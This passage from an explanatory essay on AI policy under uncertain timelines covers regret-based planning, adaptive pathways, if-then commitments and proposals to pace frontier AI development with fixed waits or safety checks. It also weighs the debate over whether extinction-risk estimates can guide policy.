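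- agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the possible plans and the main uncertainties;
- use a model to try each plan in many futures, without first deciding how likely the futures are;
- look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common;
- change the plan to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a regulator must decide when to set up inspections of AI companies. A full inspectorate costs one unit for each year it opens before the danger arrives and nine for each year it opens after. The regulator could instead keep a small team from next year, at 0.2 units a year, and start expanding it when the danger arrives. The expansion would take four months. The table shows the cost of each plan in three futures.

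| Plan | Danger in 1 year | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 12 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspectorate in 1 year | 0 | 2 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Full inspectorate in 3 years | 18 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Small team in 1 year, then expand | 3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

The small team is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. This holds only if the team can expand in less than about five and a half months. The regulator therefore knows to find out how fast it can hire inspectors, which is a much easier question to answer than when dangerous AI will arrive.

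The method still requires some judgement about probabilities. Someone has to decide whether the 12-year future is plausible enough to include, because without it the full inspectorate in one year has the smallest worst-case regret. An analyst can at least show how much this decision matters. If the other two futures are equally likely, the small team costs less on average than the full inspectorate in one year whenever the 12-year future has more than about a 28% chance.

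### Plans that change with conditions

A planner can also choose only the first step now and decide the rest later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed adaptive pathways for problems such as rising seas. The planner works out the conditions under which each measure stops being good enough. A dyke, for example, might be adequate up to a certain sea level, whatever year the sea reaches it. The planner then maps which measures could follow which, and chooses a first step that keeps good later steps open. Finally, the planner picks signs to watch and sets a trigger that leaves enough time to build the next measure.

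An institute that tests AI models could plan in the same way. Suppose its current tests work for time horizons up to 100 hours, and replacing them takes nine months. The best public models are at about 27 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they will reach 100 hours in about 13 months, so the institute should start work on new tests when they reach 41 hours, about four months from now. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, horizons would reach 100 hours in less than seven months, and the institute should have started at 18 hours, about two months ago.

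The plan still contains a forecast, but only for the next nine months instead of the next decade. Planners have decades of warning about sea level rise, but AI may pass through several steps of a pathway before anyone finishes building the first. Adaptive plans are therefore most useful for safeguards that people can put in place quickly.

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described if-then commitments for AI companies and governments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place or delay the model. For example, a company might promise to delay any model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until the model is very hard to steal or misuse. Writing a commitment means choosing the capability, the safeguards that would make it acceptable, a test that gives warning early enough, and someone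 to check the result.

A commitment to adopt safeguards once tests detect a dangerous capability can win support from people who disagree about when that capability will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2040 can sign believing that the commitment will require almost nothing before then. But the commitment helps only with errors about timing. If the danger comes from a capability nobody listed, no test will trigger the safeguards. When a safeguard is slow to build, the commitment also needs an earlier trigger, and companies have found such triggers hard to set.

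### Spreading work over short and long timelines

A single organisation often has to commit to one plan, but a funder or a whole field can back several. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a broad range of dates when transformative AI might arrive, instead of picking a short or long timeline. To do this, a planner lists possible projects, estimates how long each takes to have an effect, reduces its value by the chance that transformative AI arrives first, and then chooses a mixture. If a book takes five years to have an effect and there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

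Suppose there is a 60% chance of transformative AI within six years. A quick project is worth one unit no matter when AI arrives. Founding a new research field takes six years and is worth three units if it is done before AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 40% of three, or 1.2 units, which is more than the quick project's one.

The main objection is that work aimed at early arrival may be worth more if AI does arrive early, because fewer people will have had time to help and the risk may be greater. If the quick project is worth twice as much in that case, its expected value rises to 1.6 and it becomes the better choice. Work designed for short timelines may also remain useful if AI takes longer, whereas a research field that is only half-finished when AI arrives is of little use.

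A field with hundreds of people can prepare for both early and late arrival of advanced AI without fully settling which to prioritise. The first few projects of either kind are usually worth more than the hundredth, which favours doing some of both. Ord thinks governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more.

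### A wait of 60 to 90 days

A current proposal shows how much a plan's tolerance for error depends on its details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to help improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period.

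The table shows how much time horizons would grow over different waits if they kept doubling at a given pace.

| Wait | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05-fold | 1.09-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 60 days | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

A fixed wait gives evaluators the same number of days however fast AI is progressing, but the amount of progress made during the wait varies a lot. Fourteen days is about enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 78 days, so it would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

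A 60-day wait can delay later milestones by more than 60 days because it holds up each generation of models in turn, though research continues with the previous model, which limits the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

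Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a wait of about that length as one option for a stopgap.

The modelled effect also depends on how the law defines a "significantly" more capable model. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to large ones, a company could release a series of small improvements and never have to wait.

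A fixed wait helps when progress is faster than expected, because it slows research more when AI is accelerating research more. It has little effect when AI barely helps. Suppose researchers must use models 60 days older than they otherwise would. If AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles every six months, they would work at about 80% of their unrestricted speed. If it doubles every two months, they would work at about half their unrestricted speed.

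Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Models from the AI Futures Project suggest that keeping it up throughout the acceleration would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption of six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the critical level, waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days. Lifland is less critical and sees some value in practising the technique.

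### Days or safety checks

The main alternative is a wait that ends when the developer has passed agreed safety checks. Amodei's principles also include a rule like this, which would stop companies from training or using models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A fixed 90-day wait is 60 days too long if checking a model takes 30 days, and if checking takes 180 days, researchers will use the model for three months before the checks are finished. Tying the wait to the checks avoids both errors, at least if the checks measure the danger well.

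Westover doubts that checks on individual models give enough protection. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. The checks also miss other dangers, such as a rival or a criminal stealing the methods used to build the models. And a developer that speeds towards the threshold, planning to stop just in time, may take longer to stop than expected. But Westover also accepts that checks could delay American companies for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

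A rule stated as a number of days is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers began using it. Companies also know in advance how long the rule will delay them.

Combining the two rules would protect against more kinds of error. A law could require a wait that lasts at least 60 days and doesn't end until the checks are complete. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But because research continued, Lifland estimates from his model that the six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight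 underestimate.

Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the checks never finish. If the model can be released after a maximum time, a developer can gain by slowing the checks. If it can't be released until they finish, a disagreement among auditors can block it permanently. Legislators should choose between these defaults by comparing the harm from releasing the model too early with the harm from releasing it too late. The comparison may differ between a model that writes slightly better code and one that could run the whole research programme.

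Competition limits how long one country can wait on its own. In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 126-day delay would use up a four-month American lead over China, or about half of an eight-month lead. The loss may be smaller if, as Westover thinks, much of China's progress depends on following American work, since an American delay would then slow China too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

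### Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

All these choices depend on how bad it would be to be late, and for the worst outcomes that includes the chance that AI causes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use estimates of that chance. Extinction by AI has no similar past events to estimate from, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers. Nor does anyone have a theory of how AI and its governance will develop that is comparable to the physics and records of smaller impacts that astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster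 put it at 0.38%.

They also argue that a good track record cannot show whose estimate to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. This is because their forecasts differ on only 1% of events, and by very little on most of those.

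Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, especially when some people bear most of the burden. A ban on releasing open models, for example, would restrict everyone who uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores and effects on the economy, because people can check those.

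A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, that they would increase the risk. Policies should then also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a principle about government and does not follow from the unreliability of risk estimates. Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single probability of doom leaves out what people are assumed to do about it.

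Some policies are worth adopting despite this disagreement. Suppose a measure halves the risk. If it costs a thousandth of the loss it might prevent, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.2%, so most of the tournament's AI experts and the median superforecaster would support it. If it costs 2% of the loss, the risk has to be above 4%, so the median AI expert, who puts the risk at 3%, would reject it. People who accept this range of estimates therefore have enough information to support the cheap measure, but not to decide on the expensive one.

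Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts. Superforecasters' predictions on AI benchmarks have since proved less accurate than the experts', which weakens the case for that preference. But forecasters' accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to their long-run risk estimates, which supports the broader claim that track records cannot establish whose forecasts deserve more weight.

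### The costs of acting too soon

Acting on a forecast that overestimates the speed of AI progress uses developers' money and staff time, and it can keep useful products from people who need them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI treatments would save 100,000 lives a year, a 126-day delay would lead to about 34,500 deaths. Among people now alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 240,000. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, so the answer depends on the assumptions people make.

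Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, holding that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Much of their disagreement is about whether a pause would end. wolajacy argues that fast progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money for research. Grace thinks development would probably restart, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits.

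Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In one of their examples, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so companies could keep earning money from their existing models. A cap would therefore be less likely than a full stop to cause an AI winter, although investors might still pay less for companies with slower growth ahead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports adjusting the speed of development for a similar reason, and regards halting and later resuming from a worse position as a blunder.

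Early action can also damage the credibility of forecasters and governments. A planner who correctly aims for the 10th percentile will be early nine times out of ten, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Anyone who took the deadlines as predictions will see nine false alarms. A government can reduce the damage by publishing the probability behind its deadline and the consequences it weighed in setting it, and by choosing early measures that are easy to reverse. It would still have to ask the public for patience several times before an early deadline proved necessary.
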